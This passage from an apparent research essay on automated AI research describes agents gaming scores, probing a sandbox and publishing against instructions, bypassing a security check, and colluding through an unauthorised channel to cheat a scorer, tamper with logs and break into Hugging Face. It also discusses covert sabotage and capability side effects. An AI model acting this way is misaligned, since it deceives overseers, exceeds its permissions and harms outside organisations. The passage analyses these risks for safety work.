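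Gaming also tends to appear late. Huang and colleagues could identify its first sign in 51 of the 57 records they examined, at a median of 71% of the way through the session. In about half of these records, the agent had just come across an opportunity, such as exposed answers or a loose scoring rule. This suggests that a longer search gives an agent more chances to find a loophole, although the figures do not show that longer sessions contain more gaming overall.

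### A model that kept trying

Long sessions also give agents more opportunities to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI, the persistence that makes such a model useful also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions.

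In a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the AI model being tested found a real improvement to the training method. People had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked participants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted its results publicly.

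OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The result was genuine, so a check of its quality would have found nothing wrong. The problem was visible only when the agent's actions were compared with its instructions.

In another test, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked it, the model deliberately bypassed the check. Its comments to the user and its reasoning both described the bypass. The action was unauthorised and aimed at a better result, but the openness makes it look more like excessive determination than covert sabotage.

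Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such barriers. A simple calculation shows why persistence matters so much. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a barrier independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1% over ten attempts and about 63% over a thousand. An agent that learns from its failures could succeed more often. A barrier that looked reliable in short tests may therefore fail in a long project, even if the agent is no more inclined to break rules at any given step.

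Forgetting may also be part of the explanation. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. An agent that has forgotten a limit may break it without intending to disobey.

Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines, without good reason.

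OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It did not say how many sessions it had run, so its account gives no rate of misconduct. The incidents support the view that more working time makes unauthorised actions more likely, but they don't show that freedom to choose the question has the same effect, because people had set the model's tasks.

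### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, which gave the agents set tasks and scored the results, so they were not doing open-ended research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

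About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

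This case shows how metric gaming can lead to unauthorised actions. The agents had a fixed question and a fixed score but still went beyond their limits, and the score gave them a reason to do so. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a narrow task will keep an automated researcher in scope. Automated researchers also often work in teams, and agents that can share discoveries through a channel such as the message board can also share ways to cheat.

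Such an attack may be less likely in ordinary research. A cyber evaluation asks agents to look for security weaknesses, so breaking into a system is much closer to the assigned task than it would be in a study of sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. But automated researchers usually have more tools and working time than an ordinary chatbot, so the reduction may be smaller for them.

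Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide, it has disclosed that Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and then got into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents are also better evidence about containment failures in security tests than about open-ended research, but they show that an organisation can be mistaken about how much access its agents have.

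### Limits that get lost in a team

A team of agents may also behave worse than its members would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. In ten tasks, based on real cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, a simulated consultancy had to help a client raise profits or cut costs. The other two involved building software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

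Each task set a business goal against an ethical concern. The news system, for example, could attract more readers by recommending misinformation. For the consultancy tasks, a language model scored proposals on business value and on how well they followed principles from the document Anthropic uses to train Claude. The software tasks used direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

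With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused some tasks, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethical gap in the consultancy. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team also found the teams' proposals less ethical. The table gives the teams' average score minus the single agents' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

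| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but was unchanged on news recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Whether working in a team makes agents less ethical therefore depends on the model and the task.

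Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why the gap arose. When a manager agent divided the work, the agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore concerns their instructions didn't mention. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical objections, but others ignored them and stopped including them in emails. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own program was more balanced.

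The same thing could plausibly happen to the limits on a research project. If people tell the lead agent not to use certain data and it fails to pass this on, a subordinate agent may use the data without knowing it is off limits. That would make unauthorised actions more likely even if no agent intended them. However, Shen and colleagues studied business tasks with built-in conflicts, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally large in research teams. In the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the agents also had a simpler arrangement, in which each worked on the whole problem and shared results.

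### Sabotage that looks like honest failure

Gaming and unauthorised actions usually leave evidence, such as an inflated score or a forbidden command, but an agent that withholds effort may leave only a disappointing result. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research treats scheming as a separate obstacle from the difficulty of judging honest work, because a scheming agent might deliberately do worse research than it could, or work to undermine the research.

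On a well-defined task, an organisation can compare the result with what other agents or people have achieved. If several systems routinely close 80% of a performance gap and one closes only 20%, people will ask why that one did worse. Open-ended research offers much less to compare against, because most new ideas fail and nobody knows how well a capable, honest researcher would have done.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an honest agent succeeds on each project with probability q, and an agent that withholds effort always fails. After n failures in a row, the evidence favours withheld effort over honest work by a factor of

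1 / (1 − q)ⁿ

| Honest agent's chance of success per project | Failures needed for a factor of at least 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 5% | 90 |

Even a factor of 100 may not be enough for a firm conclusion. If the organisation initially put the chance that the agent was withholding effort at 0.1%, a factor of 100 would raise it to about 9%. The calculation also assumes that people know q, which they would have to guess for a new kind of question. It further assumes that one honest failure does not make another more likely, but an honest agent with one persistent weakness might fail every time.

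In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents gave up on ambitious ideas early. Poor judgement is the more likely explanation, since nothing in the records suggests a hidden aim and another company's model failed in much the same way. However, an agent that wanted to withhold effort might also behave like this.

Repeating a project with a different developer's model is a useful check. If the second model succeeds easily, the first one's failure needs an explanation. If both fail, the question may simply be hard, although the two models could share a weakness. The check takes as many resources as the original project. It also works less well when the agent chooses the question, because an agent could avoid valuable questions and still do good work on the ones it picked.

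A looser task gives an agent no new reason to sabotage its research, so the added freedom probably does more to hide sabotage than to cause it. The exception would be an agent that already wants to do harm but has lacked a good opportunity, which more freedom over the direction of research might provide.

### Little sign of sabotage so far

Direct tests have found little evidence that current models sabotage research of their own accord. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at a leading AI company. It asked them to help with safety research and other work, sometimes autonomously. The institute used language models to look for sabotage, then had people review the records, and confirmed no cases.

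Such tests can miss sabotage that is subtle or appears only in real work. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) also reports that current models do not appear to sabotage on their own, but that some have shown signs of covertly underperforming.

Anthropic has also assessed the risk from its own models. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, a pilot report in October 2025 concluded that the sabotage risk from its deployed models was "very low but not fully negligible". The report covered models from summer 2025, which predate the long-running systems behind the 2026 incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels used to monitor AI systems. Case studies show that such behaviour is possible but cannot establish how common it is.

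The length of training tasks is another reason to expect sabotage to remain rare for now. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Rohin Shah argued that developers train models on tasks lasting a week at most, so the models should learn to pursue short-term rewards rather than the ambitious long-term goals that would make sabotage worthwhile. If he is right, we should see plenty of metric gaming and little sabotage, which fits the evidence so far. His argument would be weaker if developers began training models on much longer projects.

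The two kinds of misconduct may be linked, however. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit the rewards in coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and attempted sabotage in 12% of cases in one test involving safety research. If that result holds more widely, training that rewards cheating could also make a model more willing to sabotage research. The paper also cites a study of models trained to seek rewards, which found no evidence that they generally tried to preserve themselves or pursued rewards beyond the current task.

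## Discoveries that advance AI capabilities

Research can have a safety cost even when the automated researcher is honest and its results are correct. A project meant to make AI systems safer may also show developers how to make them more capable, and the systems that safety researchers are trying to prepare for would then arrive sooner.

### Methods that serve both ends

Learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

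P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by 2 points, the chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. Developers then train the original model to give answers with high scores. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version of this method in 2017 as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down.

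By 2022 OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions. Its testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method mostly brought out abilities the models already had, so it is debatable whether it made them more capable. But it made them much easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the computing power used to train later models.

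Weak-to-strong training, the problem Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents, could also advance capabilities. A company without good examples of a difficult skill could use a method developed by such agents to train a model in that skill. This is only a possibility, since the one test on a production model showed no clear gain.

Research on getting models to do what people intend can advance both safety and capabilities, because a model that does so is also more useful. Other safety work does less to advance capabilities. A better test for deception, for example, probably won't help anyone train a stronger model, although it might give a company the confidence to release one sooner.

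### Findings met along the way

A side discovery may also be unrelated to the project's purpose. An agent studying sycophancy might notice that a change to the training objective makes models learn everything faster. This is more likely when agents can design their own training methods, the freedom that helped most in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy runs. An organisation that withheld this freedom would probably get fewer side discoveries, but also worse remedies for sycophancy.

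In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that AI systems become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks while remaining much weaker at other work. They write that such a system could still stumble on something broadly useful while pursuing a benchmark, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model while people are using it. They don't estimate how likely this is.

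An automated researcher free to choose its subject might also find hazardous knowledge in another science, such as biology or chemistry. Research on defending against a threat often involves learning how it works. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that biodefence researchers already have to decide which studies they can responsibly conduct, and how to keep dangerous details secret while giving communities the safety information they need.

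A company usually has to spend a lot of money and computing power to turn a better AI training method into a more capable model, whereas one person might be able to use hazardous knowledge directly to cause harm.

### Two research societies

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control by imagining two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency tightly controls what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. The controlled society seems likely to make much slower progress, while the free one may discover and spread things that should have stayed secret, such as more effective weapons.

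The comparison is a metaphor, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer no data for it. They use it to argue that nobody knows how to design a research system with the most benefit and the least risk. The comparison combines two choices that an organisation can make separately. Scientists can be free to choose their topics but not to publish, and a central agency can publish everything its scientists find.

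The experiments with teams of agents also give some reason to doubt that control always slows progress. Assigning research directions seemed to help Wen and colleagues' agents, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether sharing results helped their agents.

A central agency might also pursue a dangerous technology on purpose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. He and Einstein later warned President Roosevelt, and the American government responded with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb as quickly as it could.

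Some fields fall between the two societies. Computer security researchers, for example, try to disclose software flaws in ways that limit harm. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying such practices but warn that the lessons may not apply to automated search.

### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial discoveries, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

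The image shows why a good record so far is weak evidence that research will stay safe, but it doesn't show that a black ball exists. Bostrom leaves that question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. Whether a technology is a black ball also depends on the world that receives it. His hypothesis assumes that governments have limited power to stop individuals or solve global problems, and that at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Most individual side discoveries about AI training would be grey at worst.

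In the simple version of the urn, the colour of each ball is unpredictable, so the only way to avoid a black one is to stop drawing. Bostrom acknowledges that this is unrealistic and suggests several changes. The balls could have textures that hint at their colour. Some could be reachable only after others, and many hands could be reaching in at once. Strings could also link some balls, so that pulling one out drags along others, which are like side discoveries.

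With these changes, the order of discoveries matters even if people will eventually make all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology is ball 5,000, the protection against it is ball 6,000, and researchers draw 1,000 balls a year. The danger arrives after five years and the protection a year later. If automated researchers double the rate of drawing, the unprotected period shrinks to six months, but it begins after two and a half years, which leaves governments much less time to prepare. If researchers can recognise the protective ball and draw it first, there is no unprotected period. Bostrom calls this strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

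### How much sooner, and for whom

How much a side discovery harms safety therefore depends on who receives it and how much sooner it arrives than it otherwise would have. Suppose that a leading AI company will reach a dangerous level of capability in month 24 and a rival in month 27, and that each company's safety work will be ready in month 30. The leader will then have a dangerous system without adequate safety measures for six months, and the rival for three.

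Suppose the leader's automated researchers make a safety finding that shortens the remaining safety work by three months and a side discovery that brings dangerous capability forward by two months.

| Who receives the findings | Leader's months without protection | Rival's months without protection |
|---|---|---|
| No findings | 6 | 3 |
| Leader keeps both | 5 | 3 |
| Both companies receive both | 5 | 2 |
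| Rival receives only the safety finding | 5 | 0 |
| Rival receives only the side discovery | 5 | 5 |

The project shortens the leader's unprotected period by one month, whatever happens to the rival. The rival's outcome ranges from full protection to two extra months of danger. That worst case could arise if the leader treated its safety methods as a trade secret while the side discovery leaked. The side discovery would also do more harm if the project produced no safety finding, because the leader would then be unprotected for eight months instead of six.

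The best case requires the leader to publish one finding and keep the other secret. This may be impossible when a single method serves both purposes, as with human feedback. Secrecy also tends to be temporary. Szilard could not explain why a finding was dangerous without spreading it, and Bostrom considers censorship at best a stopgap because others can make the same discovery independently. Agents may also publish results themselves, as OpenAI's model did in the NanoGPT speedrun, where other participants quickly adopted its training method.

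But independent discovery also reduces the harm from a side discovery. Suppose another laboratory would have published the same two-month shortcut a month later. The leader would still have reached the dangerous level in month 22, so its own agents' discovery would not change that date.

Because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, other researchers would probably take longer to make a given safety finding than a given capabilities finding. This favours research that produces both kinds of finding. The advantage may shrink as more laboratories use automated researchers and duplicate each other's work more quickly.

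Who learns a hazardous finding can matter more than when they learn it. Bostrom thinks that if a technology let one person kill at least a million people, halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the few who remained could still do enormous damage. Showing a dangerous finding to half as many people may therefore reduce the risk by much less than half.

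### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

In the two-month figure, a side discovery counts as a single gain. If more capable models also speed up AI research, one gain can lead to others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot measure this effect, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

In September 2026 the company published its R&D Automation Index, which rates the work of developing its models on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did not operate fully autonomously in any measured area.

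*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Anthropic's index of Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the index will be too high. The index measures who does the work, not how quickly the models improve.

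Code output has the same limitation. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) reports that by October engineers were submitting code changes about five times as often as six months earlier. The researchers who produced that figure caution that more code is not necessarily better code.

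Faster coding speeds up research only until something else becomes the slowest step. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the researcher's speed unless the other half also gets faster. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic.

Staff surveys are not much more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

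The most direct estimate comes from METR's later work with Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the change.

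Anthropic had reported in September that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's range is wide enough that both findings could be true. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version of the report, citing confidentiality, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

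If the estimate is right, the general speed-up matters much more than the side discovery in the example. Doubling the leading company's pace from the start would bring its dangerous system forward from month 24 to month 12. If its safety work still took 30 months, the company would be unprotected for 18 months instead of six. If safety work also went twice as fast, the company would be unprotected for only three months.

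### When one improvement leads to another

A faster pace can come from a series of separate gains or from a process that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if growing AI capabilities are enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

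(g_A / g_R) × ε × 6.5 > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly the index responds to algorithmic efficiency.

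By one estimate, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates, g_A / g_R, is about 1. That makes the threshold for ε, the increase in research effort per index point, 1/6.5, or about 15%. In the model, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. At 15% per point, those seven points would nearly triple research effort, which is about what it takes to triple efficiency again.

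To estimate the actual figure, they use a 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering work varied but were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Going from no speed-up to a fourfold one over 16 points means multiplying productivity at each point by

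4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The fourfold figure works out to about 9% per point, so seven more points would not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value below 9%. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and they expect each extra point to have a larger effect than the last. They conclude that acceleration was probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

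*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The pace of progress alone cannot show whether the number is above 1, because progress can be fast while it is below 1, and it can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

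A side discovery can advance AI capabilities by more than its initial gain if it leads to further improvements. As a simplified example, suppose that each improvement leads to another half its size in the next cycle. A side discovery worth two months of progress would lead to further gains of one month, then half a month, and so on, for a total of four months including the original two. If each improvement led to a larger one, the total would keep growing until something, such as a shortage of computing power, limited it.

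### Counting side discoveries

None of these estimates separates side discoveries from deliberate work on capabilities. Side discoveries from safety research are probably a small part of the total at a company like Anthropic. According to Raj, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July. If safety and other research produced useful capability findings at the same rate per unit of computing power, other research would produce about 16 for every one from safety work. However, Anthropic cautions that this share may understate how much safety work it does, because safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models.

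An organisation could estimate how often its automated safety projects produce discoveries that advance capabilities by having capabilities researchers examine a random sample of results. They would judge whether each result could improve a model, how much time it would save, and how soon someone else would probably have found it. If they found no such discoveries in 300 results, the organisation could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Agents that produced 10,000 results a year could still make up to 100 of these discoveries, and one large discovery could matter more than all the others.

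## Safety problems that open-endedness researchers have not solved

Researchers who study open-ended search have published lists of safety problems, some with tests for measuring progress. Ecoffet and colleagues believed their 2020 paper was the first to examine how open-ended search affects AI safety. They made few firm recommendations because so little was known, and proposed experiments instead. Most of these would use small, low-stakes systems such as simulated robots, so that researchers could study the problems before a search was powerful enough to do serious harm.

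### Forking one run into many

A researcher could measure how predictable a search is by letting it run for a fixed time, copying its complete state, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. If the copies reach similar results, their shared history largely determined the outcome, while widely different results mean that chance events after the copying mattered more.

Biologists already replay the evolution of bacteria by reviving frozen samples from different points in an experiment. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) applied this method to a search that evolves small computer programs. The programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither, and only three of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution. For each of those three, Ferguson and Lalejini restarted the search 100 times from every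 generation and counted how many restarts succeeded.

In one population, the success rate of restarts jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. Nearly every restart was already succeeding eighteen generations before the original run found its solution. In another population, the rate rose from 5% to 62% while the best score rose only from 75% to 76%. Anyone watching only the scores would have missed when success became likely. If the outcome had been a dangerous capability, they would have lost most of their warning time.

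This search was directed because the programs had a fixed goal. Earlier experiments with self-copying digital organisms come somewhat closer to what Ecoffet and colleagues proposed. In one experiment, a single harmful mutation made a form of learning 64 percentage points more likely to evolve, and the learning appeared 26 steps later in the line of descent.

Replaying a search also has limits as a safety tool. As Ferguson and Lalejini point out, it takes longer than letting the search finish, so replays can explain a result but cannot be used to warn people about the run in progress. Replaying their three populations took about 36,700 restarts. Replays can also miss rare outcomes. If each restart had a 1% chance of producing a harmful result, there would be about a 37% chance that 100 restarts produced none.

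Searches that use language models also vary a lot from run to run. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, ran more than 760 searches in which language models proposed programs and an automatic scorer graded them. On a packing puzzle, identical set-ups could end in separate clusters of scores, such as 44 and 72, so the average of 58 matched no actual run. Two runs with the same current score can also have different chances of improving, because the model sees a different history of earlier attempts in each.

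Ellis and Castro suspect that small early differences commit a run to one cluster or another. They could not test this because they started every run afresh. A natural next step would be to fork runs partway through.

### Learning which incentives work

Ecoffet and colleagues also asked whether researchers can steer an open-ended search by changing its incentives. They proposed training a controller, a program that receives an exact statement of the desired result and chooses the search's incentives. In a simulated world, for example, the controller could decide which creatures breed. Researchers would then check whether the resulting agents matched the statement.

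The test deliberately avoids the difficulty of turning human wishes into a formula by giving the controller a perfect statement of the goal. If the controller still cannot steer the search, people with a vague idea of what they want will probably do no better. A simpler experiment would vary many settings of a search and look for any that reliably change the outcome.

Ellis and Castro's runs resemble this simpler experiment, although they too had a fixed score. Replacing a basic search method with EvoX raised Claude Opus 4.6's median score by 46 points, while replacing it with AdaEvolve lowered the score by 5. AdaEvolve also lowered GPT-5.4's score by 29 points but raised a third system's by 24. A steering method that works with one model may therefore have the opposite effect on another, and an organisation might have to retest its incentives whenever it changes models.

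In 2024, Hughes and colleagues still considered it an open problem to direct a system towards a goal while keeping it open-ended. They warned that a system searching all of mathematics, for example, might spend its time on obscure theorems.

### Understanding what a search invents

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, for instance by finding which inputs activate a particular neuron. Its methods often need a lot of manual work and suit particular network designs. An open-ended search might produce a design that none of these methods fit. Ecoffet and colleagues compare understanding such a design to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have not yet managed.

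Researchers wanted methods that work automatically on unfamiliar designs, but found the problem too poorly defined to turn into a standard test. As a first step, they suggested applying existing methods to agents from current open-ended searches to see where the methods fail.

Hughes and colleagues point to 2023 research in which one language model wrote explanations of individual neurons in another. This saves human work, but both models had a familiar design, so the research does not show that the method would work on a new design. Hughes and colleagues add that a tool that could keep explaining whatever an open-ended search produced would have to be a "universal explainer", which is a formidable goal in itself.

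The problem is less severe for most current automated researchers because they produce code and papers that people can read. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers, for example, read an agent's modified code and found that it was cheating. Such cheating would be much harder to catch if agents began to invent new kinds of neural network whose behaviour depended on billions of learned numbers.

### Human guidance at scale

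People can guide a search by choosing which results it should build on. In Picbreeder, a website from the 2000s, visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. In a 2014 experiment, combining human choices with novelty search made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether such guidance could also make the results safer. They also asked whether a model of human preferences could make most of the choices, since people are too slow to judge every result.

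Researchers have since used language models to judge which tasks people would find interesting. This addresses the cost, but interesting results are not necessarily safe. Sheth and colleagues warn that such models may also misjudge what people value and reward results that are new but uninformative or misleading.

How well people can guide a system also depends on which results they see. Hughes and colleagues argue that the system should alert them to unexpected and possibly important results. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which monitors that use little compute screen every result and pass doubtful ones to more capable monitors or people. If the first monitors passed on 1% of 10,000 results, people would have only 100 to read, but they would never see a dangerous result among the other 9,900.

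### Finding good results without testing catastrophic ones

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding desirable results without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. For example, an engineer might want to discover new ways for a robot to move without trying any that would destroy the robot.

Their proposed benchmark uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. It starts with random solutions, then repeatedly picks one at random and modifies it (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). It tests the modified solution and keeps it if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there (*DEI*, 2026).

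In the benchmark, researchers label some cells desirable and others undesirable. The search has to find high-scoring solutions for the desirable cells without finding any for the undesirable ones. It can do this only by choosing which solutions to modify. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested using an existing system that evolves images, with a cell for each category that an image classifier recognises.

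A hypothetical search for drone designs shows why this is difficult. The grid sorts drones by weight and speed, and each number is the efficiency score, out of 100, of the best drone in that cell. The goal is to find a light, fast drone that scores at least 80. Heavy, fast drones are forbidden because they could kill someone in a crash. For simplicity, finding even one forbidden drone counts as failure, whatever its score.

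| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Empty (wanted) | 40 | Empty (forbidden) |
| Medium speed | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Slow | 50 | 65 | 70 |

Suppose the algorithm picks the light, medium-speed drone and changes its wings. The new drone is light and fast and scores 58, so it takes the empty cell. Any later light, fast drone must score more than 58 to replace it.

Now suppose that a modified drone is equally likely to stay in its parent's cell or move to one directly above, below or beside it. Starting from the grid above, ordinary MAP-Elites picks one of seven drones at random. Two of them can produce a light, fast drone, each with a chance of 1/4, so the chance of getting one in the next round is

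2 × (1/7) × (1/4) = 1/14

The chance of getting a heavy, fast drone is also 1/14, so the search is as likely to fill the forbidden cell first as the wanted one.

A safer rule is to modify only the light, medium-speed drone and, once the search finds it, the light, fast drone. Neither can turn into a heavy, fast drone in a single change. The chance of reaching the wanted cell from the original grid also rises from 1/14 to 1/4, because the search no longer spends time on irrelevant designs.

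But the safer rule could exclude a necessary stepping stone. Perhaps the only way to reach a score of 80 is to start with the medium-weight, fast drone and make it lighter. A quarter of that drone's offspring would be heavy and fast, which is the forbidden cell. If the search needed ten attempts, the chance that all ten would avoid that cell would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

Occasional large changes are another problem. Suppose one modification in 100 sends a drone to a random cell in the grid. Even under the safer rule, the chance of producing at least one forbidden drone in 500 attempts would be

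1 − (1 − 1/900)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 43%

A check that caught 95% of forbidden designs before testing would reduce this to about 3%. But the check would have to identify dangerous designs without testing them, which is hardest for kinds of design nobody has tried.

MAP-Elites also has to test a solution to find out which cell it belongs in, so it will have flown a dangerous drone before that drone appears in the grid. This is harmless in a simulation, but it means that success on the benchmark would not fully solve the original problem. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler test, in which novelty search has to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without trying any that crash the robot into a wall.

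One search of recent preprints found no attempt at either test, but it may have missed work that uses different terms. Related research on safe exploration tries to stop agents from taking dangerous actions while they learn, but it usually assumes that the agent has a fixed task.

### From simulation to the real world

Running an open-ended search in the real world is often too expensive or dangerous, so researchers train agents in simulation. The agents may then fail in the real world because the simulation left something out. Open-ended search makes these failures harder to study because it can produce many agents and many environments. POET, for example, evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, and a physical test would mean building those courses by hand.

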